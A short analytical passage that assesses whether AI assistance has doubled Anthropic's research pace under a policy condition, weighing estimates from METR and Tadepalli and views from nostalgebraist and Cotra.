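The condition about pace compares Anthropic's current progress with the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and with the pace it would expect now without AI. On the first comparison, METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just short of double, and its overall judgment was about 2. The second comparison is more demanding because AI assistance has to double the pace by itself. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times its old pace without AI, and 1.9 is only 1.6 times that. On that assumption, METR's central estimates imply that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace by itself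 by October.

The other condition is that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's figure of 80 percent clearly meets it. Tadepalli's 44 percent might too, since "substantially" doesn't have to mean "mostly". But the policy contrasts automation with causes such as more compute, and in Tadepalli's calculation extra experiment compute contributes nearly as much as AI. If nostalgebraist is right about the whole year, the condition isn't met, however fast the models are improving.

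Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if one accepts METR's judgment and uses the historical pace as the comparison. The public evidence alone makes it plausible that AI has caused an observed doubling, but doesn't establish it. Anthropic's declaration can't settle the matter, because a company can expect to reach a doubling without having reached it yet.
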